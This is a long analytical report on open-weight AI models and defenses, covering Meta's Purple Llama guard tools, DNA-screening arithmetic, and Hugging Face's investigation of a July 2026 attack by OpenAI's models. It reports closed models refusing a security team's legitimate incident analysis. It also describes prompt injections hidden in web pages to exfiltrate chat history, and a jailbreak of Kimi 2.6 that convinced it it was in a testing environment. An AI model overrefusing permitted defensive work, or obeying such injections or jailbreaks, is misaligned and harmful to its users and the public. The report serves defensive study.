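Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, disputes the defender argument. It did not sign Nvidia's July letter. OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories but added their names within days. On July 27, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite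 at least as likely.

Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, showed that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models were far from giving beginners this ability, but it cannot settle whether stronger models could, which is Amodei's concern. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers).

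Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that developers of closed models stand to gain when governments scrutinize open ones, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, so action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product. Amodei denies that he has ever aimed to shield American companies from competition, and the testing he proposes would also apply to Anthropic.

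The signatories have interests too. Some, like Nvidia, supply the people who run open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points to others, such as Replit, that can save money by building their services on these models.

Amodei's biological example is also a problem for Meta, because Zuckerberg's August essay proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic objects that Zuckerberg never explains how this would handle an engineered pandemic, which nobody could undo afterwards.

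### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model release can require of an outside defense. Suppose 10 people try to buy dangerous DNA in a year and screening misses 20% of them, so 2 get through. A developer then releases a model that makes the project look feasible to more people, and attempts rise to 15. If screening stays the same, 3 people get through. To keep the total at 2, the miss rate has to fall to 13.3% (2 of 15). Suppliers must then stop 13 people instead of 8, an increase equal to the 5 attempts the release added.

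A model could also help people evade the check. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organization GovAI, considers future AI systems that help attackers get around DNA screening. If the release also raised the miss rate to 25%, nearly 4 of the 15 would get through.

The model might instead make buyers more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks together 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If attempts stayed at 10, screening would need a miss rate of about 15% to offset the central estimate and 8.5% to offset the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, screening would not have to improve. This uncertainty makes it hard to set a budget for screening.

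In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. For screening alone to offset that fivefold increase, the miss rate in the example would have to fall from 20% to 4%.

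According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, experts thought mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, among other measures, would bring the risk back close to its starting level. For open models, reducing the risk would depend more on screening.

### Who should pay

Lowering the miss rate from 20% to 13.3% costs money. The developer's release created the need, but DNA suppliers and whoever funds their tools would normally pay. If nobody pays, the public bears the risk from the third person who gets through. The objection is that a developer who cites screening as a reason to publish is relying on a defense that others fund. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor outside defenses, accept much of this. They write that such defenses impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses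 because they profit from the beneficial ones. They add that the law has no tool to enforce this.

Developers can reply that screening is a public good that protects even people who never paid for it, so private companies will tend to spend too little on it and governments should step in. FAI's open letter to US legislators, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asks for a legal requirement, and its signatories include Kapoor and the heads of several AI developers. This is a good answer to the question of who should require screening. But a legal requirement without funding would leave suppliers to pay for expert review, and until legislators pass one, some suppliers will keep shipping unchecked orders.

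The letter also supports a second reply, that the case for screening predates AI. Scientists and governments recognized the danger decades ago, and suppliers formed their consortium in 2009. This reply holds for the first 10 attempts in the example, which would have called for screening even if nobody had built a language model, but not for the 5 that the release added.

Developers can also argue that a free model is a contribution. In cybersecurity, this is sometimes clearly true. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the records of the July attack, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself. A DNA supplier mainly needs help with the cost of screening, so it gains much less from a free model.

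Even if developers owe a share, it is hard to calculate. Suppose five companies each publish a model, and each release raises attempts by 10%. Attempts rise from 10 to about 16, and the miss rate has to fall to 12.4%, yet each company can truthfully say that its own model added little. Closed models may add attempts too. A joint fund would avoid the impossible task of tracing each attempt to a particular model.

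Kapoor and colleagues ask open developers to disclose which safety practices they carry out and which they leave to others. A company that relies on DNA suppliers to screen out dangerous orders could say so before it publishes a model, and estimate how many of those orders the suppliers miss. Suppliers would then at least know that the company was relying on them, and could dispute the estimate.

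## Experiments on Meta's Purple Llama tools

In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free tools for making products built on AI models safer and for testing the models themselves. Meta published experiments along with most of them, so outsiders can judge the tools by their results.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists three parts of the first release in *Announcing Purple Llama*: a 27-page guide to responsible use, a guard model called Llama Guard, and a set of tests called CyberSecEval. He was disappointed that Meta mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. Willison thought this problem mattered far more than the ones CyberSecEval covered. Meta added tests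 for prompt injection four months later, and much of its newer software addresses the problem.

Meta publishes the tests and a code scanner it added later under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. It releases the guard models under its own Llama licenses, which also allow commercial use but set more conditions.

### Filters for prompts, answers and code

Meta made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model, and introduced it in *Llama Guard* (2023). Willison saw it as an openly released alternative to OpenAI's moderation service, which customers can use only through OpenAI. A company places Llama Guard between its users and its chatbot, where it labels each user message and each chatbot answer safe or unsafe according to categories the company can change. The company's own software then handles the unsafe messages. Llama Guard 3, from July 2024, can also recognize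 attempts to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, checks images as well as text.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter on both the requests to two Llama 3 models and the models' answers. With the filter, the larger model complied with 50.4% fewer requests for help with cyberattacks, and the smaller one with 53.9% fewer. But the filter also blocked 10% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. When it checked the answers alone, it blocked 2% of these requests, a difference that a company with customers in computer security would notice.

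Meta released Prompt Guard, a much smaller model, in July 2024 to detect injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model ignore its rules. In Meta's tests, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 3.9% of harmless prompts. At that rate, an application that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would get about 390 false alarms a day. In a separate test, Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

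*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta narrowed what Prompt Guard 2 detects. The first version of Prompt Guard tried to detect any attempt to redirect a model, but it made too many mistakes because it had no information about what the user wanted the model to do. The new version looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques. On Meta's private English test set, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. A smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 88.7% and ran almost five times as fast. Outsiders can't repeat this test because Meta has not published the data.

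Prompt Guard 2 reads only 512 tokens at a time, about a page of text, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises companies to split longer prompts and scan the pieces in parallel. Meta still offered this documentation in August 2026, alongside the documentation for its Muse models.

Code Shield, which Meta released with Llama 3 in 2024, checks code written by AI models. If a coding assistant copies a popular database query from the web that would let an outsider insert their own commands, Code Shield rejects the code and the assistant tries again. It runs quickly because it relies on fixed rules, which cover about 50 types of weakness. A first scan takes about 60 milliseconds, and only about 10% of the code needs a slower second scan. In samples that Meta's staff labeled by hand, 96% of the code the rules flagged was insecure, but the rules missed about a fifth of the insecure code. Wan and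 colleagues recommend that companies run other security checks as well.

### LlamaFirewall and the reasoning of agents

An AI agent can browse websites, send emails or change software on a user's behalf, so a successful prompt injection can do more damage than a chatbot's rude answer. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 to protect agents and uses it in its own products. It combines Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield with a new check called AlignmentCheck.

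For example, a user asks an agent to plan a beach vacation, and the agent opens a travel site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another address. Prompt Guard scans the page and may discard it. If Prompt Guard misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck may still catch the attack. It uses a large language model to judge, from the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, whether the agent is still working on the vacation. If the agent has begun to collect the user's private messages, LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it sends anything.

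Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two checks together on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 realistic tasks for agents. They ran the checks on recordings of ten AI models attempting the tasks with and without an injected instruction. They counted an attack as blocked if either check flagged it, and a task as failed if either check wrongly flagged a harmless run.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
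|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck together stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks. Prompt Guard alone barely reduced the number of tasks completed. AlignmentCheck provided most of the protection, but it needs a large model such as Llama 4 Maverick, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run. A small company might therefore use only Prompt Guard and accept more risk.

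The experiment probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. The recordings contained only one style of attack, which was not designed to get past LlamaFirewall. Meta also built 600 scenarios, half of them harmless, with seven injection techniques. On these, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless cases. Meta still describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

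### How much models help attackers

CyberSecEval is a set of tests and does not block anything by itself. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), which reviews 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, calls it the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for language models.

In December 2023, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues published the first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. One of the two questions it covered was how often models write insecure code by accident. They searched open-source software for lines that matched 189 risky patterns. They then gave a model either the ten lines before each match or a plain-English request for the same code, and checked whether the model made the same mistake. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI suggested insecure code 30% of the time on average. The models that were better at programming tended to suggest it more often,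 perhaps because they had learned insecure patterns from human code more thoroughly.

Bhatt and colleagues also measured how often the models would help with a cyberattack. Security engineers wrote fragments of requests, and software combined them into 1,000 prompts covering ten stages of an attack, from finding a target to stealing its data. The models complied with 53% of the requests on average. Other language models graded the answers. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those the graders had marked as helpful to an attacker were helpful, and that the graders had missed 16% of the helpful ones. The 2026 reviewers note that Meta did not report how often its human judges agreed with each other.

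These compliance scores measure a model with its refusals intact, so they are weak evidence of what someone could do after removing those refusals. They are more useful to a company that offers the model to the public and wants to know how often it will help a customer who intends harm.

In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which added tests for prompt injection and code-interpreter abuse. On each model tested, between 26% and 41% of the injection attempts succeeded. Meta also added harmless requests that look malicious, to identify models that refuse too much.

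CyberSecEval 3, from July 2024, reported later scores for some of the same problems. The largest Llama 3 model suggested insecure code in 31% of the tests where it completed existing code and 39% of those where it followed an instruction. It did slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo on both. Prompt injections still succeeded 20% to 40% of the time across the models.

Most of the new tests in this version concerned harm to other people, the main risk when anyone can download a model. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on a different computer using both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model had no moderation, so it resembled one whose safeguards an attacker had removed.

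The novices completed 22% more stages of the attack with the model and took about nine minutes less per stage. The experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the stages of a challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal. But the study could detect only large effects, and everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice. Some people also ran short of time then, which would have hidden a benefit. Like the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the study is better evidence against a dramatic improvement than against a modest one.

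Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 attack a Windows computer 85 times without human help. It found open ports, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. In a simulated phishing test, human graders rated persuasion at 2.62 out of 5 for Llama 3 405B and 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta took this as a sign that Llama was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available.

These results supported the release of Llama 3, but they are weak evidence about current models. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, Google researchers had already improved results on CyberSecEval 2 up to twentyfold in 2024 by giving the same models better tools and letting them work in several steps. By July 2026, Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk from Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards.

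### How well models help defenders

In April 2025, Meta announced CyberSecEval 4 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). Its two main additions, AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval, shifted the emphasis to measuring how well AI can do defensive work. They matter more than the earlier versions for Meta's argument that open models help defenders.

AutoPatchBench tests whether AI can repair software flaws. It contains 136 real flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a fix that a human developer wrote. The flaws were found by fuzzing, which feeds a program random input until it crashes. For its first experiment, Meta (2025) used the 113 flaws caused by a single function. A simple program gave an AI model the crash report and the relevant code, asked for a repaired function, and tried again if the new code failed to run or still crashed.

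About 60% of the flaws received a patch that stopped the original crash. Such a patch can still be wrong, for example if it breaks something the program is supposed to do. Meta therefore fuzzed each patched program for another ten minutes and compared its behavior with that of the version the human developer had repaired. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that passed these tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate, for instance, fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

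Even the further tests accepted some bad patches. Meta's security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the extra fuzzing. Twelve also passed the comparison with the human fix, but the experts accepted only five of them. By that standard, Llama 4 Maverick correctly repaired about 4% of the 113 flaws. The comparison was still useful because it rejected 32 bad patches and no good ones, which would have left the experts only 12 to review.

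Other groups have since tested newer models on different flaws:

- In *SEC-bench* (2025), the best AI agents repaired 34.0% of the flaws.
- In early 2026, the best setups produced correct patches for about 45 of 63 flaws, or 71%, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). Even the weakest setup managed about 57%. Team Atlanta chose a wide range of ordinary flaws, not especially difficult ones.
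- In August 2026, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six difficult flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* explains that the flaws were too recent for the models to have learned the fixes in training. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The models fully closed the flaw 47% of the time, according to CyberScoop, and only 26.0% of the patches did so without changing how the program behaved, according to noze's *Model-generated patches*.

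These scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI has become much better at routine repairs and is still unreliable on difficult ones. Some of the improvement may come from memorization. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark, published in September 2026, in which about one in four fixes by AI agents reproduced a patch the model had memorized. It also reports that checking only whether the crash stops makes success rates look 1.83 times as high on average, the same problem Meta had identified more than a year earlier.

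A maintainer who relies on AI-written patches therefore still needs someone to review them. Meta's benchmark can help tool builders reduce that work, but it doesn't pay for reviewers or get patches installed.

Meta built CyberSOCEval with CrowdStrike for the staff of security operations centers, who watch an organization's computers for signs of attack. For this benchmark, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran real malicious programs in an isolated Windows system, recorded what the programs did, and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the records. Another 588 questions test whether a model can draw conclusions from 45 published reports on attackers and their methods. A question can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and no others.

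Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly. On the reports, they scored 43% to 53% when they read images of the pages, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they received the text. Random guessing would score about 1% to 2%, so the models did much better than chance, but not well enough for a security team to rely on them alone. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3, did not outperform the others as they had in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them on this kind of work.

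The scores date from September 2025 and were corrected that autumn after Microsoft's security researchers reported a bug in the malware test. They could find it because Meta and CrowdStrike had published the code. Deason and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or Claude 4, and current models may do considerably better.

Llama models drafted most of the questions, which could favor Meta's models, although security experts checked every question. Deason and colleagues also warn that a multiple-choice score does not predict how a model will perform in a particular company. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), other researchers used the benchmark's report questions to test small models they had trained for security work, but skipped the malware questions because the records were too long for their models.

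### Which tools are outside defenses

The table applies the test for outside defenses to each part of Purple Llama.

| Component | Whom it protects | Does it still work against someone who removes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A company that runs a chatbot, its users, and people whom a customer might harm with it | No. An attacker with a private copy of the model does not run the filter |
| Prompt Guard | A company whose AI model reads messages or web pages from strangers, and its users | No for the attacker's own model, but it still scans what the attacker sends to the company |
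| Code Shield | A company that uses AI to write software, and its customers | No for the attacker's own code, but it still keeps some flaws out of the company's software |
| LlamaFirewall, including AlignmentCheck | A company that runs AI agents, and its users | No for the attacker's own agent, but it still checks the company's agent |
| CyberSecEval 1 to 3 | Developers and companies that are choosing or improving a model | It blocks nothing, with or without an attacker |
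| AutoPatchBench | Software maintainers, if it leads to better repair tools | It blocks nothing itself, but a correct patch would still work |
| CyberSOCEval | Security teams, if it leads to better analysis tools | It blocks nothing itself, but a security team's analysis would still work |

Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall do better on this test than Llama Guard because the defender installs them in its own AI products. A criminal can use an unrestricted model to write prompt injections, but the company's scanner will still check each one before the company's agent reads it. To that extent the two tools are outside defenses, but they protect only the AI products of the companies that install them, and a company without AI agents has no use for them.

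Code Shield's benefit is similar but less direct. If it keeps a flaw out of a bank's software, an attacker can't exploit that flaw, whatever model they use. It does nothing about flaws that human programmers put into older software, so the attacker can look for those instead.

None of Purple Llama's components checks DNA orders or helps suppliers decide whether to ship them. Llama Guard can block a dangerous question about biology, but only on a service that uses it.

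### Why Meta builds optional safeguards

Meta says it aims to help developers build products safely. It launched Purple Llama to "level the playing field" for developers, in words quoted by Willison. A large company can hire a team to design filters for its chatbot, and a small company with a single programmer can now download them. In *Llama Protections*, Meta adds that no single filter can prevent every risk and advises developers to combine several.

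Chennabasappa and colleagues also argue that open filters are better than the ones built into closed services, because companies can inspect and change them. They compare LlamaFirewall with Snort, a free program that detects network attacks using rules that many people contribute. In an interview for Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa said this openness lets outsiders add their own detectors. The argument is reasonable for companies defending a product, but attackers can also study an open filter to look for what it misses.

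Meta also has a commercial interest in these tools, since companies are more likely to build on Llama if they can make it safe cheaply. This doesn't make the tools less useful, but it helps explain why most of them protect companies that build with AI models rather than people who may never use one.

In Meta's 2024 experiments, Wan and colleagues judged the risks to applications with optional guardrails in place, because they expected developers to install them as good practice. This is fair for a company that wants to protect its own product. For most of the risks to other people, they tested the models without guardrails, which is the right choice for weights that anyone can download. But to reduce those risks, they recommended using Llama Guard on cloud services that host the model, which cannot affect an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

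Honest companies benefit from these free tools. Llama Guard roughly halved compliance with attack requests, and LlamaFirewall greatly reduced successful prompt injections. A company can also measure its own mix of customers and choose how many false alarms to tolerate. Through the Llama Defenders Program, Meta offers selected organizations more security software.

The filters are weaker against people who deliberately try to evade them. Researchers outside Meta have repeatedly defeated guard models, including Meta's. Wan and colleagues expected this, and Meta has strengthened Prompt Guard against some known forms of evasion. A company should therefore treat a guard model as one layer of protection and not rely on the developer's own test scores.

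Other developers give away similar filters. In 2024 Google released ShieldGemma, a family of guard models built on Gemma that check text for problems such as harassment and dangerous content, and it later added a version for images. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, covers 119 languages and has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so a company can decide how strict to be. One version checks an answer while another model is still writing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, reasons about whether a message breaks a policy written by the company using it. This makes the rules easy to change, but the model is much larger than Prompt Guard, so it costs more to run. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write their own rules for what a chatbot may receive or answer.

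Each of these has strengths for particular products. A company with customers in many languages, for example, may well prefer Alibaba's guard model to Meta's. But like Llama Guard, all of them are optional.

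## Who uses the tools, and what incidents show

Meta's experiments measured how its tools perform under test conditions, but they can't show whether anyone relies on the tools or whether attacks fail as a result. There is less evidence from actual use, and it consists mostly of announcements, download counts and accounts from organizations that defended themselves with open-weight models. Many of those organizations benefit when open models look useful.

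### The Llama Defenders Program

Meta started the Llama Defenders Program in April 2025 to give selected organizations open, early-access and closed security tools. Meta announced three at the launch. One, which Meta already used internally, labels an organization's documents by sensitivity so that unauthorized people can't open them and an AI assistant that searches company files doesn't repeat their contents. The other two detect AI-generated speech, which fraudsters can use to impersonate a customer or an executive on the phone.

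Three companies were working with Meta to build the audio detectors into their systems: AT&T and Bell Canada, which run phone networks, and Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. One detector is meant to recognize generated speech, so it could help a phone company identify a scam call even if the scammer made the voice with a private copy of a model. The other detector looks for a watermark, a hidden signal that some speech software adds to its output. It offers much less protection because a scammer can choose software that adds no watermark.

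Meta has said little about how well any of this worked. In May 2026, after Meta launched Muse Spark, its protections page still named the three companies as partners but gave no figures for calls checked or fraud prevented. *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on the tools' launch, likewise covers only what the tools could help organizations do.

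The missing results matter more now that Meta's framework lists the program as a way for outside defenders to get early access to models. None of the three partners Meta has named is an open-source project or a security firm.

### Downloads and maintenance of Purple Llama

Meta keeps the code for Purple Llama on the code-sharing site GitHub. By late June 2026, more than two months after Muse Spark came out, Meta had archived its Llama 3 and Code Llama repositories, making them read-only, but Purple Llama was still open to changes. About 4,200 GitHub users had starred Purple Llama by then. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, counted about 2,900 in March 2025. A star is a bookmark, so the increase shows interest in the tools but not whether people run them.

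New work on the tools seems to have slowed. Meta released the latest version of LlamaFirewall on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software, on May 29, 2025, and had not replaced it a year later. According to Exceeds AI, which automatically summarizes programmers' work, one contributor to Purple Llama added and repaired benchmarks between August and November 2025, but only updated outside components and tidied the code in January and February 2026. One person's record is weak evidence about a whole team, though it fits the release dates.

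LlamaFirewall's last release came almost a year before Muse Spark, so Meta's move away from Llama can't fully explain why the releases stopped. The lack of updates matters because a filter that attackers can study needs more upkeep than most software.

In the month to early May 2026, PyPI recorded 6,256 downloads of LlamaFirewall, the package that Chennabasappa and colleagues created. PyPI Stats, a site that publishes such counts, warns that they may include automated traffic, such as a company's servers reinstalling a package for every product test, so the number of users is probably much smaller. For a rough comparison, pepy.tech lists 621,348 downloads in 30 days, about a hundred times as many, for *llama-cpp-python*, a package that people use to run AI models on their own machines. Some gap is expected because most people who run a model at home have no AI agent to protect, but its size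 is consistent with optional safeguards reaching only a small share of the people who run open models.

These counts also leave out Llama Guard, whose weights companies download separately, and one download of LlamaFirewall could protect a product with millions of users. Use by other software projects is a somewhat better sign of adoption. Mozilla.ai, for instance, supports Llama Guard 3 in its software for guard models, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. It deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4 because of the image-processing software that model needs. When Meta released Llama Guard 4, a product manager at Hugging Face called it the "best thing out of LlamaCon", Meta's developer event, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

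### How Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on the company's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the investigation, which used none of Meta's tools.

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts. Its staff then gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, identified which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

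The staff had started with closed models through the developers' paid services. Investigating an attack requires showing the model real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites the company's later technical account in reporting that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

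The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released about a month earlier, according to Fortune (2026). They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log had to leave the company.

Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in showing that they helped. But OpenAI, which had less reason to promote a rival's model, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies first spoke. The estimate that this saved days is Hugging Face's own, and the company doesn't say what further damage the faster analysis prevented.

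Some people have claimed more than this. In its announcement of a new industry alliance, discussed below, Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack "and contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credits the model with the analysis but lists the containment separately, as work that included closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Nvidia's version isn't baseless, since a list of the credentials the intruder had touched would have helped staff replace them, but staff still had to do the repairs.

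In this case, the need to keep stolen credentials in-house is a stronger reason to have an open model than the closed services' refusals. Even a closed service that never refused would have required Hugging Face to send the credentials to an outside provider. Developers of closed services could reduce refusals of defenders' requests by approving trusted investigators in advance. Hugging Face shared its experience with the providers and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

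Hugging Face advises other organizations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. Companies with AI engineers and powerful servers can follow this advice more easily. A commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for everyone else, but the company's account contains no test that would answer the question.

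Z.ai made the investigation easier because it had published a capable general model, which the defenders happened to need, though it had done nothing for Hugging Face in particular. It helped more deliberately by having security partners test GLM-5.3 before releasing it.

### Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, citing the Hugging Face case as its main example. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the aim is to ensure that defenders everywhere have advanced open tools "they can trust and control". Axios counted more than 25 other companies at the launch, and a week later the alliance had over 120 members. They include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, large users of AI such as Visa and Uber, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

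Of the ten developers covered here, only Nvidia, Microsoft and Mistral are on the alliance's partner list, which Nvidia has lengthened since the launch. Meta, OpenAI and Google signed the July letter in favor of open weights but are not on the list. Z.ai is not on it either, although Nvidia cites work done by Z.ai's model as the reason for the alliance.

The members promise to develop and share open security tools, and to use them to fix and disclose software flaws. Nvidia is contributing models, data and a research project that makes the behavior of AI agents easier to test and trace. The founding statement does not include a budget, number of staff or deadline. In it, Nvidia asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools.

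The first joint product is a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation asked for public comments on it on August 4, as Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced. Organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and a group that no single company controls would study the reports and publish advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks near misses would be the most valuable part. An AI agent that tries to get somewhere it shouldn't and fails rarely makes the news, and there may be no flaw to patch afterwards. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a section for such requests for comment.

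SAFE would help against misuse of open-weight models to the extent that victims report attacks. A criminal who runs a model privately will not report anything, but the company they attack can, and other companies could then watch for the same method.

Members have also shared many individual tools, which vary in how much they help once an attacker has removed a model's safeguards:

- Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa published tools that help programmers find flaws in their own code, and Cisco released two small models that locate known flaws in a company's software. These tools can serve outside defenses if someone then fixes the flaws.
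- IBM and Red Hat offer digitally signed patches for open-source software, which let users check that a fix is genuine. This addresses the installation step, where many repairs stall.
- Mistral released Shieldstral, a guard model with open weights. Like Llama Guard, it is an optional safeguard.
- Uber published parts of the system with which it monitors its own AI agents. The system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, one of the few deployment figures that any member has given.

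Several of these projects would probably exist without the alliance. Two on Nvidia's own list, NeMo Guardrails and Garak, a program that tests models for weaknesses, are older than the alliance. Most of the evidence of benefit also comes from the members themselves. For example, CrowdStrike reports that its further-trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano model wrote investigation queries with 96% accuracy in internal tests. The result is encouraging for security teams, but outsiders can't yet check it.

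The alliance's work concerns software and AI agents. None of the tools it has announced would help a DNA supplier screen an order.

### Criminal use of open-weight models

Defenders have a reason to publicize their successes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim, repeated by White House AI adviser David Sacks, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused the work. The developer said the job cost $250. Nobody appears to have checked the repairs independently, and Meta's patching benchmark showed how often repairs that look successful turn out to be wrong.

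Criminals don't publish descriptions like this, and with open weights, investigators also lose the best alternative source, the developer's own monitoring. CBS News describes how Anthropic could detect people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", ban their accounts and report them. Moonshot could not do the same for a downloaded copy of Kimi. A tally of published cases will therefore overstate how prone closed models are to misuse relative to open ones.

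Tests by researchers can partly fill the gap. In 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by convincing the model that it was in a safe testing environment. Over a week of testing, the model produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents, and offered further plans without a specific request. Mindgard informed Moonshot and had received no reply when CBS News reported the test. The test shows that a person could obtain such answers, but not that a criminal has done so, that the instructions were correct, or that they went beyond what a search engine would have found.

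Harm from open models is easier to document when the output itself reaches the victim. Victims could see the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined, and researchers could trace the kind of tool that made them. A computer break-in leaves weaker clues, because the victim sees the commands the intruder ran, which a person, a closed model or an open model could have written.

### What case reports can establish

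The Hugging Face case is good evidence of a real benefit. A named company used a named model for a specific job after other models had refused to do it, and another company confirmed part of the account. The case disproves the claim that open weights only help attackers.

A collection of success stories can't show whether defenders gain on balance, because that depends on how often each side benefits and by how much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year open models help 40 companies investigate break-ins and help criminals commit 10 additional break-ins. If all 40 companies publish their stories and investigators identify the model in only one of the 10 crimes, the public record will show 40 benefits and one harm. If each faster investigation saves $50,000 and each additional break-in costs $1 million, defenders have saved $2 million and victims have lost $10 million. If each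 investigation instead saves $300,000, the savings total $12 million and exceed the losses.

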